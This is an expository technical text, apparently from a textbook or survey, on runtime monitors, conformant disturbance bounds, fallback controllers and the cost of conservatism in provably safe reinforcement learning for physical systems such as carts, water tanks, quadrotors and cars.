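A program that evaluates such a condition during operation is a *runtime monitor*. This one tests simulation conformance for a single transition.

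The cart in the earlier example had disturbances of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5 m, and the last one pushed it into a wall. With the reachset-conformant model's bound of $\alpha \approx 0.133$, the monitor would have raised an alarm after the second step, in time to halt the cart. This was luck, because if the second disturbance had been within the bound, the first sign of trouble would have been the jump into the wall.

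Sensor noise makes the monitor less sensitive. If each reading can be off by up to $\rho$, the difference between two readings can be off from the true movement by up to $2\rho$, so the monitor must allow deviations of up to $\alpha + 2\rho$ to avoid false alarms. With $\alpha = 0.1$ m and $\rho = 0.05$ m, the limit is 0.2 m. A constant disturbance of 0.15 m per step exceeds the model's bound, but the measured deviation may never exceed the monitor's limit.

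Comparing readings that are $n$ steps apart helps, because the noise enters only twice:

$$\Bigl|z_{k+n} - z_k - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1} u_i\Bigr| \le n\alpha + 2\rho.$$

Here $z_k$ is the reading at step $k$. Over five steps the limit is 0.6 m and the constant disturbance produces a measured deviation of at least 0.65 m, so the monitor is certain to detect it. By then, the cart is 0.25 m further along than the model allows.

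### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The condition takes one line of algebra for the cart, but it is easy to get wrong by hand for models with differential equations and several control choices. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover to derive the condition automatically from the same model used in the safety proof.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most $m$ litres and now contains $x$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller chooses a net flow $f$ between −1 litre per second (draining) and $(m-x)/\varepsilon$. The amount of water then changes at the rate $f$ until the next decision. The prover shows that every run of this model keeps the amount between 0 and $m$.

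The monitor needs a different kind of statement. In differential dynamic logic, the language of the KeYmaera X prover, $[\text{tank}]\,P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of the tank model, and $\langle\text{tank}\rangle\,P$ means that it holds after at least one. The safety proof uses the square brackets. The monitor starts from

$$\langle\text{tank}\rangle\,(x = x^+ \text{ and } f = f^+ \text{ and } t = t^+),$$

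where the plus signs mark the newly measured amount, flow and elapsed time. The formula is true if the model has a run that leads from the old measurements to the new ones.

The prover then simplifies this formula step by step. It replaces the endless loop of control decisions with a single pass and turns the controller's free choice into "there is a flow $f$ within the limits". It solves the differential equation, which gives $x + fT$ after $T$ seconds, and inserts the measured flow and time for $f$ and $T$. What remains is plain arithmetic:

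$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

The prover can't prove these conditions in advance because they depend on the measurements. They become the monitor, and each new measurement that satisfies them completes the proof for one step of the real run. The procedure also prevents mistakes such as misreading a clock reset. The model resets its clock with the command $t := 0$, so someone who reads the condition off the model by hand might require $t^+ = 0$, even though the clock keeps running after the reset.

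Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of successive measurements satisfies the monitor, the latest measured state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof. The result covers only measured states and requires measurements to be as accurate as the model assumes.

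The exact tank model would cause many false alarms, since no real tank fills at precisely the commanded rate. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add bounds for sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance. Their extended model lets the tank drain arbitrarily fast, because a leak can't make it overflow. The monitor then tolerates any leak but still reacts to unexpected inflow.

Mitsch and Platzer also derived monitors for models of cruise control, speed limits, European train control and a ground robot. Evaluating a monitor is quick because the time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. Rounding errors could make a computer accept a condition that is slightly false, so they calculate with intervals that contain the exact values. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and evaluated the resulting controller and monitors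 on commodity robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, so the monitors check this during operation.

### Alarms that come too late

Monitoring the safety condition itself is not enough, because an alarm raised when the water exceeds $m$ comes after the tank has overflowed. A program can often recover from an error by stopping and trying something else, but Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a physical system can't turn back time.

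A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the actuators, so the machine can discard a command that the verified model doesn't allow and use a safe one instead. The monitor is similar to the safety function in provably safe reinforcement learning. Deviations in the physics are harder to handle than bad commands, because a monitor can detect them only after they have happened.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9, and the controller decides every 2 s. A net inflow of 0.5 litres per second is allowed because it would just fill the tank by the next decision. If the inlet valve jams fully open and delivers 1 litre per second, the monitor correctly detects the fault at the next measurement, but by then 1 litre has overflowed.

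Mitsch and Platzer deal with this by adding a *prediction monitor*. Before each command takes effect, it checks whether the state would stay acceptable until the next decision even if the physics deviated from the model by up to $\delta$. For the tank, the condition is

$$x + (f + \delta)\,\varepsilon \le m.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ litres per second, the controller may choose at most 0.3 litres per second instead of 0.5. This margin covers small deviations but not the jammed valve, which adds 0.7 litres per second to the chosen flow.

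An engineer can also cover the jammed valve by using a physical limit. If the inlet pipe can't deliver more than 1 litre per second, a tank with 8 litres or less at the start of a cycle can't overflow before the next measurement. The controller can then open the outlet, which drains 1 litre per second and keeps the level from rising. With more frequent measurements the tank could be fuller, containing up to 9.8 litres at the start of a cycle if the controller makes a decision every 0.2 s.

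Mitsch and Platzer state that no method can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model between two measurements. Without a known limit, the monitor still detects deviations at the next measurement, but the system can only respond as best it can, without a guarantee of safety.

### Learning the disturbance bound in flight

A fixed bound has to cover the worst disturbance anywhere, even if the disturbance is usually small. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) instead learn a bound that depends on the state, and keep testing it against new measurements. They tried this on quadrotors learning to control their height.

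The model of vertical flight consists of thrust, gravity and an unknown acceleration $d(x)$, which depends on the height and vertical speed $x$. After each measurement, the program subtracts the modelled acceleration from the observed one, which gives a noisy sample of $d$. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from samples, then gives a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every state. The disturbance bound is the interval

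$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,],$$

with $z \approx 1.96$ for a 95% probability at each state. The interval is narrow where the drone has flown a lot and wide where it hasn't.

The next step ignores probabilities and treats flight as a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the worst disturbance in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$. The game's value, $V(x)$, is the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling that the drone will ever have from state $x$ if both sides play perfectly. While $V(x)$ is positive, the learning controller may do anything. When $V(x)$ reaches zero, the program takes over with the action that raises $V$ the most. An action that only kept $V$ from falling would be enough if the bound were right, but the larger correction leaves more room for error if it is wrong.

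Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound doesn't have to be right everywhere. If it is correct in every state where $V$ equals, say, 0.2 m, the safe action can keep the drone from crossing to smaller values of $V$, however wrong the bound is elsewhere. A drone with $V = 0.5$ m therefore stays safe if, for at least one value of $V$ between 0 and 0.5 m, the bound is correct in every state with that value. Ideally the program would take over once the probability that such a value exists became too low, but computing that probability is too slow for many robots.

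The experiments used a simpler test. The program computes the probability, given all measurements so far, that the true disturbance at the current state lies inside the bound. If new data shift the estimate by one standard deviation without changing its spread, this probability falls from 95% to 83%. A shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. The system switches to the safe action when the probability drops below a chosen threshold. Unlike the cart's monitor, this test can trigger before any measurement has left the allowed interval. However, the guarantee applies only to the current state, where the safe action has at least the computed probability of not reducing $V$.

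In one flight, the drone began with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere and computed a new one after 10 s. With so little data, the new bound was too narrow and made too many states look safe. The measured disturbances soon came close to the limits of this bound, and the program repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. A bound computed from 20 s of data was more accurate, and the learning controller could continue.

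### The fan experiment

The hardest test used an unmodelled disturbance. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered its normal model errors. After about 45 s, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan on the ground, aimed sideways at the quadrotor and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor had to work harder to stabilise itself against the wind, and this effort also disturbed its vertical motion.

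Without ongoing testing of the model, the drone hit the ground several times, even though the worst-case safety controller was active throughout. With the testing, the program detected the mismatch near the floor, took control and kept the drone out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The paper shows one flight of each kind, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't measure how reliable it is. The experiment also falls outside the theory, which assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, because switching on a fan changes the disturbance at the same height and speed. The test still worked, partly because the disturbance grew gradually as the drone descended and the safe action took the drone upwards, where the model was still accurate. A gust that struck at full strength just above the floor would have left less time to react.

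### Revising the bound after every miss

Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds in the quadrotor experiment, and it can take minutes for other systems. Adjusting a single error margin is much faster. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, do this with a form of conformal prediction designed for data that arrive in sequence and aren't exchangeable. Their program predicts how far the next action will leave the system from the unsafe region, and subtracts a margin based on past prediction errors. It adjusts the miss rate $a_k$ that it uses to choose the margin by

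$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \delta\,(a^* - e_k),$$

where $a^*$ is the target miss rate, $\delta$ now sets the speed of adjustment, and $e_k$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise.

With a target miss rate of 5%, each miss lowers $a_k$ by $0.95\,\delta$, which widens the margin, and each success raises $a_k$ by $0.05\,\delta$. Nineteen successes offset one miss, so over a long run about one prediction in 20 falls outside its margin. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of the errors, so it suits a controller whose behaviour changes as it learns.

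However, the rule has two weaknesses as a basis for a safety proof. At ten predictions per second, one miss in 20 means a miss every two seconds on average. The rule also limits only the long-run share of misses, so they could cluster at the most dangerous moments. Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulation, starting from data they had already collected safely.

A simple rule for a hard bound is to enlarge the uncertainty set whenever a measurement falls outside it, and never to shrink it. Set-based prediction does something similar when it raises the assumed maximum speed of a pedestrian who starts to run. The enlarged set covers every measurement so far, but the next disturbance can still fall outside it.

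### Choosing among several models

Sometimes a system does not know which of several models applies, for example whether the road is dry, wet or icy. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), a learning agent starts with several candidate models and discards those that its observations contradict. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) summarise this approach in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, saying that the agent has to learn how to safely identify the most accurate model.

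An experiment that separates two models may be dangerous under one of them. Suppose a car at 20 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road, 5 m/s² on a wet one and 2 m/s² on ice. Its stopping distances are 25, 40 and 100 m. While all three conditions remain possible, the car has to keep 100 m clear. If it brakes gently and reaches 3 m/s², it rules out ice, and 40 m is then enough. To rule out the wet road, it has to brake harder than 5 m/s², which is safe to try if it has 40 m of free road.

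All this assumes that one of the candidate models is right. If the road is covered in oil and allows only 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop, and even the most cautious candidate is unsafe. Braking would eventually refute all three models, but driving at a steady speed gives no information about grip, so the car could travel for miles before detecting the problem. This also assumes that the right model stays the same. A car that discarded the wet-road model in the sunshine needs it back when rain starts, so it can rule out a model only while the conditions in which it gathered the evidence last.

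### Can the machine still trust its fallback?

After an alarm, the machine switches to a fallback action such as braking, which engineers have usually verified using the same model that has just failed.

Mitsch and Platzer proved in 2018 that a fallback can restore safety, provided that the physics follow the model once the fallback takes over. If a command is bad, the fallback replaces it before it takes effect. If the physics deviate from the model, the theorem assumes that the fallback starts from the last state before the deviation. A real monitor detects the deviation only at the next measurement, when the system has already left that state. The machine therefore needs a safety margin to cover the delay, and its designers need a reason to believe that the model describes the fallback correctly even though it has just described something else wrongly.

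Sometimes there is good reason to expect a fallback to work even after the model has failed. The fan disturbed the drone near the floor, and the fallback was to climb, which took the drone away from the disturbance. A blocked camera doesn't weaken a car's brakes, so the car can still stop as predicted if it knew the road ahead was free before the camera was blocked.

Worn brakes are worse because they affect the fallback itself. On the wet road of the earlier example, wear that reduces the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² increases its stopping distance from 43 m to 53 m. A monitor can't detect this while the car is cruising, because nothing it measures depends on the brakes. The alarm comes during the emergency stop, when there is no second fallback. Regular brake tests would help, but gentle ones don't show how hard the car can brake in an emergency.

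Engineers can instead verify the fallback with a larger uncertainty set than the one used for normal operation. Suppose the cart's disturbance is normally at most 0.1 m per step and can never exceed 0.5 m, even after a fault. If a fault can last, the step before the alarm and every step of the fallback must be safe under a 0.5 m disturbance. The safety proof then depends entirely on the larger bound, and the monitor for 0.1 m only provides an early warning. The smaller bound allows a smaller margin only if engineers can show that the fault will end soon or that it affects the fallback less than it affects normal driving.

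Treating a stop as safe also assumes that the machine can stop, stay stopped and be in no danger where it stands. A car on a hill needs a brake that holds, and a drone falls if it stops its motors. In the 2018 paper, an aircraft avoids another by flying in a circle, since neither can stop in mid-air. That manoeuvre is safe only if the other aircraft keeps flying straight, as the model assumes.

A monitor also can't warn of something that doesn't affect its measurements. In the earlier robot arm example, falling gripper pressure changes nothing that the monitor checks. When the part drops, the arm becomes lighter and may jerk upwards, which the monitor can detect, but by then the part is already falling.

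## What does over-approximation cost?

Verifying a fallback with a larger uncertainty set makes its guarantee more trustworthy, but it also leaves fewer actions that pass the safety check. Suppose a cart must stay within 1 m of the middle of a rail and follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 0.5, \qquad |w_k| \le \alpha.$$

The safety function accepts a command $u_k$ only if no allowed disturbance can push the cart past the limit, now or later. When the cart is 0.9 m to the right of the middle, this requires $0.9 + u_k + \alpha \le 1$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ m, the function accepts commands from −0.5 to 0 m, which is half of the range. The share falls to 30% with $\alpha = 0.3$ m and to 10% with $\alpha = 0.5$ m.

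When $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 m, the worst disturbance is stronger than the controller's strongest correction. With $\alpha = 0.6$ m, it exceeds that correction by 0.1 m at every step and can push the cart past the limit within six steps, even from the middle of the rail. For any longer run, no command passes the safety check in any state. A small increase in the uncertainty set can therefore turn a cautious controller into one that can't operate.

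### Growth over the prediction horizon

How fast a reachable set grows depends on the system as well as on the disturbance. For $x_{k+1} = a x_k + w_k$ with a known starting state, the half-width of the reachable set follows

$$r_{k+1} = |a|\,r_k + \alpha, \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

The table compares a stable and an unstable system with the same bound, $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Steps | Half-width, stable ($a = 0.8$) | Half-width, unstable ($a = 1.2$) |
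|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 18.7 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 118 |

In the stable system, old disturbances fade, and the half-width never exceeds $\alpha/(1-a) = 0.5$. The unstable system amplifies every old disturbance by 20% per step, much as a small tilt of an upright pole grows. Halving $\alpha$ halves every number in the table, but in the unstable system the set reaches the same size only three or four steps later.

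Engineers can't simply shorten the prediction, because it has to reach a permanently safe state. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 4 s to stop. Using a control invariant set doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers have to account for the same disturbances when computing it.

### Is the model or the algorithm too cautious?

The growth in the table belongs to the model, which can really produce every value in those sets. Other conservatism comes from the computation. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, list four sources of it in their own safety check:

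- The algorithm encloses the exact reachable set in a larger one.
- It bounds its approximation error for all possible commands at once, although the machine will carry out only one.
- It allows for uncertainty by moving the faces of each obstacle outwards, which enlarges the obstacle more than necessary.
- It considers only one type of control law, such as a constant command, and so overlooks other safe plans.

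More computation, such as using shorter time steps or splitting the sets, can make all four as small as desired, but it doesn't change the uncertainty set. To find out which kind of conservatism is blocking a task, an engineer can simulate the model with extreme disturbances. If a run reaches the unsafe set, a better algorithm won't make the check pass. If none does, finer settings are worth trying, provided that the model's conformance doesn't depend on the looser sets.

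Kochdumper and colleagues reduce the algorithm's share with *polynomial zonotopes*. These allow squares and products of the numbers that multiply a zonotope's generators, so they can represent curved sets. They also preserve the link between each command and the states that follow from it. Suppose a number $\lambda$ between −1 and 1 stands for the command, and the resulting position is

$$3 + \lambda + 0.5\lambda^2 \pm 0.1 \text{ m}.$$

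To stay short of a wall at 4 m, the controller needs $\lambda + 0.5\lambda^2 < 0.9$, which allows commands up to about 0.67. An ordinary zonotope has to replace $0.5\lambda^2$ with an independent uncertainty between 0 and 0.5, which allows commands only up to 0.4.

The check was tested on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with set-based prediction for the other vehicles. Without the check, a trained agent collided in 10 scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With it, the agent never collided and reached its goal in 1,925. With a faster version of the check, which merged similar constraints and was slightly more conservative, the agent reached its goal in 1,924.

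These results show that a sufficiently tight safety check need not reduce performance, but they don't isolate the effect of polynomial zonotopes, because the traffic experiment enclosed them in ordinary zonotopes to save time before searching for a safe action. A more direct comparison tested the method against an earlier one on a simulated drone flying through 100 tunnels. Both methods intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, but the average correction was 1.13 m/s, down from 1.22 m/s with the earlier method. Part of this reduction may come from the way safe actions were found, because the earlier method picked them by random sampling.

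Kochdumper and colleagues also fitted noise bounds to recordings of a physical model racing car, half a metre long. In the drives they show, the car reached its goal with the safety check and hit an obstacle without it.

### The reinforcement learning benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a planar quadrotor hovering. All three correction methods used the same control invariant set. The learning algorithms were TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They trained every combination ten times.

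No agent with a safety function violated the limits in either task. The table gives average results for the trained quadrotor agents. Rewards closer to zero are better. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Violation rate, no safety function | Reward, no safety function | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
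| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| PPO, discrete | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

With DQN, the corrected agents all scored between −0.15 and −0.05. For three of the algorithms in the table, the safety function greatly improved the reward because the unprotected agent had failed at the task. Any loss of reward from the safety function is easier to see with discrete PPO, because its unprotected agent ended up safe anyway. The corrected agents did no better than that agent and often did worse.

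Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and intervened least. With SAC, projection still corrected about half of the trained agent's actions, compared with 5% for replacement. Masking did well with TD3 (−0.16) and badly with continuous PPO (−0.43). For continuous actions, masking could only use a box of safe actions centred on the middle of the full range, which adds further conservatism. With such a box, the cart at 0.9 m would have only the command 0 left if $\alpha = 0.1$ m, and no commands if $\alpha = 0.3$ m.

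The penalty in the table is a fixed amount that Krasowski and colleagues subtracted from the reward whenever the safety function corrected an action. Without it, the agent receives the reward of the corrected action and has little reason to stop proposing unsafe ones. On average, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, though it didn't help every algorithm. Training the agent as if it had chosen the corrected action worked badly with replacement. Continuous PPO trained this way still needed corrections in 86% of steps, probably because PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy.

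The simulator drew the quadrotor's disturbances from the same set that the safety function assumed, up to 0.1 m/s² in each direction. The zero violations therefore show that the methods work when the model is right, but they are not evidence that any model conforms to a real drone, which might meet a gust that accelerates it by 0.2 m/s². The test was also fairly mild, because independent random disturbances rarely stay near their worst case for many steps. The uncertainty set never changed, so the benchmark doesn't measure how reward falls as the set grows.

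### Deciding whether to try learning

Training a learning controller can take hours of computation, and a conformant model can help an engineer decide whether to attempt it. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, propose a screening test that starts by fitting a reachset-conformant model to recorded data. The test then simulates two conventional controllers that plan ahead with this model, under disturbances drawn at random from the fitted set. One assumes that there are no disturbances, and the other knows them all in advance. If their costs are $c_{\text{nom}}$ and $c_*$, the *knowledge advantage* is

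$$\kappa = \text{average of } \Bigl(1 - \frac{c_*}{c_{\text{nom}}}\Bigr).$$

If $\kappa$ is close to zero, better knowledge of the disturbances would hardly help, so the conventional controller is good enough. If $\kappa$ is high, a second step tests whether the model's errors depend on the state and command. To allow for chance, the test also pairs the errors from one run with the states and commands from another, and checks whether the dependence is stronger in the real pairing. The resulting *learnability* $\rho$ is 0 if the dependence is no stronger, and can reach 1 if it is.

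Schulte and colleagues then trained agents with PPO and SAC to check the test's verdicts. The table gives the better agent's average cost.

| Problem | $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | Cost, conventional | Cost, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, velocity noise | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pole on a cart, noise in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Pole on a cart, unmodelled track force | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
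| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | not needed | 1332.1 | 1345.5 |
| Quadrotor, unmodelled ground effect | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

Learning did better only in the case that passed both steps of the test. Where the result was against learning, running the test was 7 to 21 times faster than tuning and training an agent. However, five simulated problems are a small sample, and fitting the conformant model took more than two hours for a system with ten outputs.

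The test measures control cost, not safety, so a system with a low $\kappa$ may still have an uncertainty set too large for a safety proof. An unnecessarily wide set can also inflate $\kappa$, because the test draws its disturbances from that set. The second step also helps with safety models, because an engineer may be able to move state-dependent error out of the uncertainty set and into the equations.

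### Ways to reduce conservatism

More recordings of the same kind don't shrink a fitted uncertainty set. ConfID, the identification method of Lützow and colleagues, already makes the sets as small as the recordings permit. Each new recording can only add requirements that the sets must meet, which improves coverage. Data do reduce conservatism when a bound reflects ignorance. For example, if a drone's mass is known only to within 0.25 kg, weighing it allows a tighter bound. Krasowski and colleagues also point to methods that learn how the disturbance bound varies with the state and action. But a bound learned from too little data can be too narrow, as happened with Fisac and colleagues' drone after ten seconds of flight.

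A model with richer structure can use smaller error bounds. If a car may drive at 40 m/s, a model without air drag has to allow an error of 0.4 m/s² at every speed. If the equations include drag, the error allowed for drag only has to cover the uncertainty about its size. But the equations are then nonlinear, which makes tight reachable sets harder to compute. Each additional fitted bound also requires more data for the same guaranteed coverage.

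**Separate models for each operating mode.** In the earlier braking example, a single model for dry and wet roads requires a 43 m gap everywhere. Separate models allow a 30 m gap on dry roads, but each needs its own data, and the car must reliably recognise which one applies. Switching between models must also be safe. If the car keeps a 30 m gap and then drives onto a wet stretch, it may have no acceptable action under the wet-road model.

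**Feedback during prediction.** A prediction with a fixed sequence of commands leaves out the controller's corrections for deviations. In the unstable system of the first table, adding the correction $u_k = -0.4\,x_k$ changes the factor from 1.2 to 0.8, which reduces the half-width after 20 steps from 18.7 to 0.49. Kochdumper and colleagues used feedback in the traffic scenarios for this reason.

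The corrections use up part of the available control. Here they can reach $0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.2$, so if commands are limited to ±0.5, only ±0.3 remains for the task. Sensor errors also enter through the feedback and widen the set again. The prediction is valid only if the machine applies the same feedback, so the learning agent has to work with that control law.

### Shrinking the sets until the task succeeds

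When no remedy is enough, reducing the bounds until the machine can do its work can leave recorded disturbances outside the model. Suppose the recordings of the cart include a disturbance of 0.6 m, so the safety function accepts no command. An engineer lowers $\alpha$ to 0.4 m, and the cart starts moving. At 0.9 m, the safety function now accepts a command of −0.3 m. If the 0.6 m disturbance occurs again, the cart ends up at 1.2 m, past the limit. The proof is still correct for the model, but the recordings had already shown that the model was wrong.

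The same happens with any model that ConfID has fitted. For a linear model, sets with a lower total cost than the fitted ones must exclude at least one recording, because otherwise the program would have returned them. The coverage bound no longer applies either, since it holds only for the sets that the program computed from the data.

Even if no recording contradicts the smaller set, the task's success with it is not evidence that the set covers everything the machine can do, because success depends on what the engineer wants the machine to do. For example, Hsieh and colleagues sized a perception model to make their proof succeed, and it matched the real network poorly in places.

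An engineer can justify a smaller bound with new evidence about the machine, for example that a faulty sensor produced the 0.6 m reading. Without such evidence, the machine or its task has to change. A stronger motor that can correct 0.7 m per step would keep the cart within its limits despite a 0.6 m disturbance, whereas a longer rail would only delay the failure.

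## What can be done when no adequate safety model exists?

The cart with the 0.6 m disturbance has a safety model, but the uncertainty set is too wide for the cart to do its work. Other machines have no known bound on their uncertainty. A car maker that has never tested a new tyre on ice can't state how little grip the tyre may have there. A model can also omit a variable that matters. For example, a robot arm's model may include the joint angles and speeds but not the gripper's pressure.

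By the rule of Krasowski and colleagues, provably safe reinforcement learning doesn't apply to the tyre or the gripper, because neither has a conformant model. It applies to the cart only in theory, because the safety function avoids unsafe commands by rejecting every command.

More data would help with the tyre, since tests on ice could supply a bound. More recordings of the cart can't remove the 0.6 m disturbance already observed, and more recordings of the arm's joints won't help until someone thinks to measure the pressure. Where more data doesn't help, engineers have to accept a weaker guarantee, make the task easier or leave the machine switched off.

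| Method | What engineers need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and constrained learning | Trials in which they can recognise violations | No guarantee during learning, a tested failure rate afterwards |
| Safe exploration | A safe starting region and smooth dynamics | Safety with a stated probability, even during learning |
| Probabilistic shield | Probabilities for what each action leads to | A limit on the estimated risk of each action |
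| Reachable sets from data | A noise bound and the right form of equations | A hard guarantee if both are correct |
| Limits on speed, force or place | A crude bound that holds within the limits | A hard guarantee for an easier task |

### Penalties and constrained learning

Penalties require the least knowledge. Engineers subtract from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, and the agent gradually learns to avoid it. Krasowski and colleagues say the main advantage is that this requires no explicit model of the machine or its surroundings. But because the agent learns what is unsafe by doing it, they consider these methods promising mainly where unsafe actions do little damage. Even a trained agent can act unsafely if it exploits a detail the reward omits or meets states unlike those in its training.

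The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on the evidence that the policy is safe. Their program looks for a policy that maximises

$$\lambda R - (1-\lambda)\,C,$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an episode and $C$ is its total cost from violations. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 with one violation per episode, another earns 8 with none, and each violation costs 1. The safe policy scores higher when $\lambda$ is below one third. Above that, the program prefers the unsafe policy until new violations lower its confidence again.

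The requirement might be 99% confidence that a trained policy completes at least 95% of episodes without a violation. To check this, the program runs test episodes. It initially treats every success rate (the share of episodes without a violation) between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and updates these probabilities after each episode. After $s$ episodes without a violation, the probability that the true success rate is at least $p$ is $1-p^{\,s+1}$, so 89 clean episodes are enough. If one episode has a violation, the check takes 129 episodes in total. If the required success rate is 99.9% instead of 95%, it takes 4,602 clean episodes.

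This check counts violations whatever their cause, so a dropped part counts even if nobody has thought of gripper pressure. That makes such tests useful when important variables may be missing. But in a simulator, the gripper fails only if a programmer has included that failure. On a real robot, parts may fall while the agent learns, because the basic learning scheme that Belzner and Wirsing describe ensures safety only once it has converged. The test result also applies only to episodes like those tested.

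### Exploring outwards from a safe region

Some methods start from a small set of states that engineers know to be safe and enlarge it as they collect data. Krasowski and colleagues count the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) among them. This method estimates the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, as Fisac and colleagues did for their quadrotors, and assumes that the dynamics can't change faster than a known rate between neighbouring states.

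Suppose an uneven rail pushes the cart by an amount that depends only on the cart's position. The push is 0.1 m in the middle and changes by at most 0.5 m for every metre of rail, so at 0.4 m from the middle it is at most 0.3 m. The cart can correct 0.5 m per step, so it can go there and measure. If the push there is also 0.1 m, the bound at 0.8 m falls from 0.5 to 0.3 m, and the cart can explore further.

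Assuming smoothness makes it possible to draw conclusions about places the cart hasn't visited. If a bad joint in the rail at 0.6 m pushes the cart by 0.7 m, the assumption is false, but the error shows up only when the cart gets there. Real measurements are also noisy. A Gaussian process accounts for the noise by giving intervals that contain the true push with a stated probability, so the resulting guarantee is probabilistic even if the dynamics are smooth.

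The method of Zhou and colleagues, which adjusts its error margin after every miss, is a recent example. It starts with a known nominal model and learns only the part that this model leaves out. To keep the system safe, it uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive in safe states, and requires

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k).$$

Let $h$ be the cart's distance from the limit and $\gamma = 0.2$. A cart 0.5 m from the limit must still be at least 0.4 m away after the next step and at least 0.32 m away after the step after that, so it can approach the limit but never cross it. Since the prediction may be wrong, the program constrains the predicted distance to be at least 0.4 m plus the current error margin.

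An ordinary Gaussian process would soon become too slow, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Zhou and colleagues therefore approximate it with a weighted sum of a fixed number of functions. The program still needs safely collected starting data to form a reasonable first estimate of its uncertainty.

Safe exploration offers no protection against a missing variable such as the gripper's pressure.

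### Shields that work with probabilities

A *probabilistic shield* blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. It needs a model with probabilities, such as the interval Markov decision process that Badings and colleagues built from wind samples.

Shields can help when the worst disturbance is rare. Suppose the cart's 0.6 m disturbance occurs once in 10,000 steps on average, and all its other disturbances stay below 0.3 m. A shield could then allow any command that aims for a position within 0.4 m of the middle. One 0.6 m disturbance would leave the cart just inside its 1 m limit, and only a second one in the next step could take it past that limit. If these large disturbances are independent, the chance of two in any given pair of consecutive steps is one in 100 million. If a loose motor mount causes them, a second may well follow the first, and this figure is far too low.

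The shield's threshold also has to account for the length of the run, because small risks add up over many actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that such methods sometimes miss unsafe actions.

### Reachable sets directly from noisy data

Amr Alanwar and colleagues developed a way to compute reachable sets without first choosing one model. For a linear system, their method finds a set of models that contains every model consistent with the recordings and a given noise bound. It then computes the states the system could reach under any of these models.

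An example with one unknown shows how this works. Let the system be

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1,$$

with an unknown constant $a$. In one recorded step the state went from 1 to 0.85, so $a$ is between 0.75 and 0.95. In another it went from 2 to 1.62, so $a$ is between 0.76 and 0.86. Both must hold, which leaves the range from 0.76 to 0.86. From a state of 3, the next state is then between $0.76\cdot3-0.1 = 2.18$ and $0.86\cdot3+0.1 = 2.68$. If the noise bound is correct, this interval is certain to contain the true next state, although nobody knows $a$.

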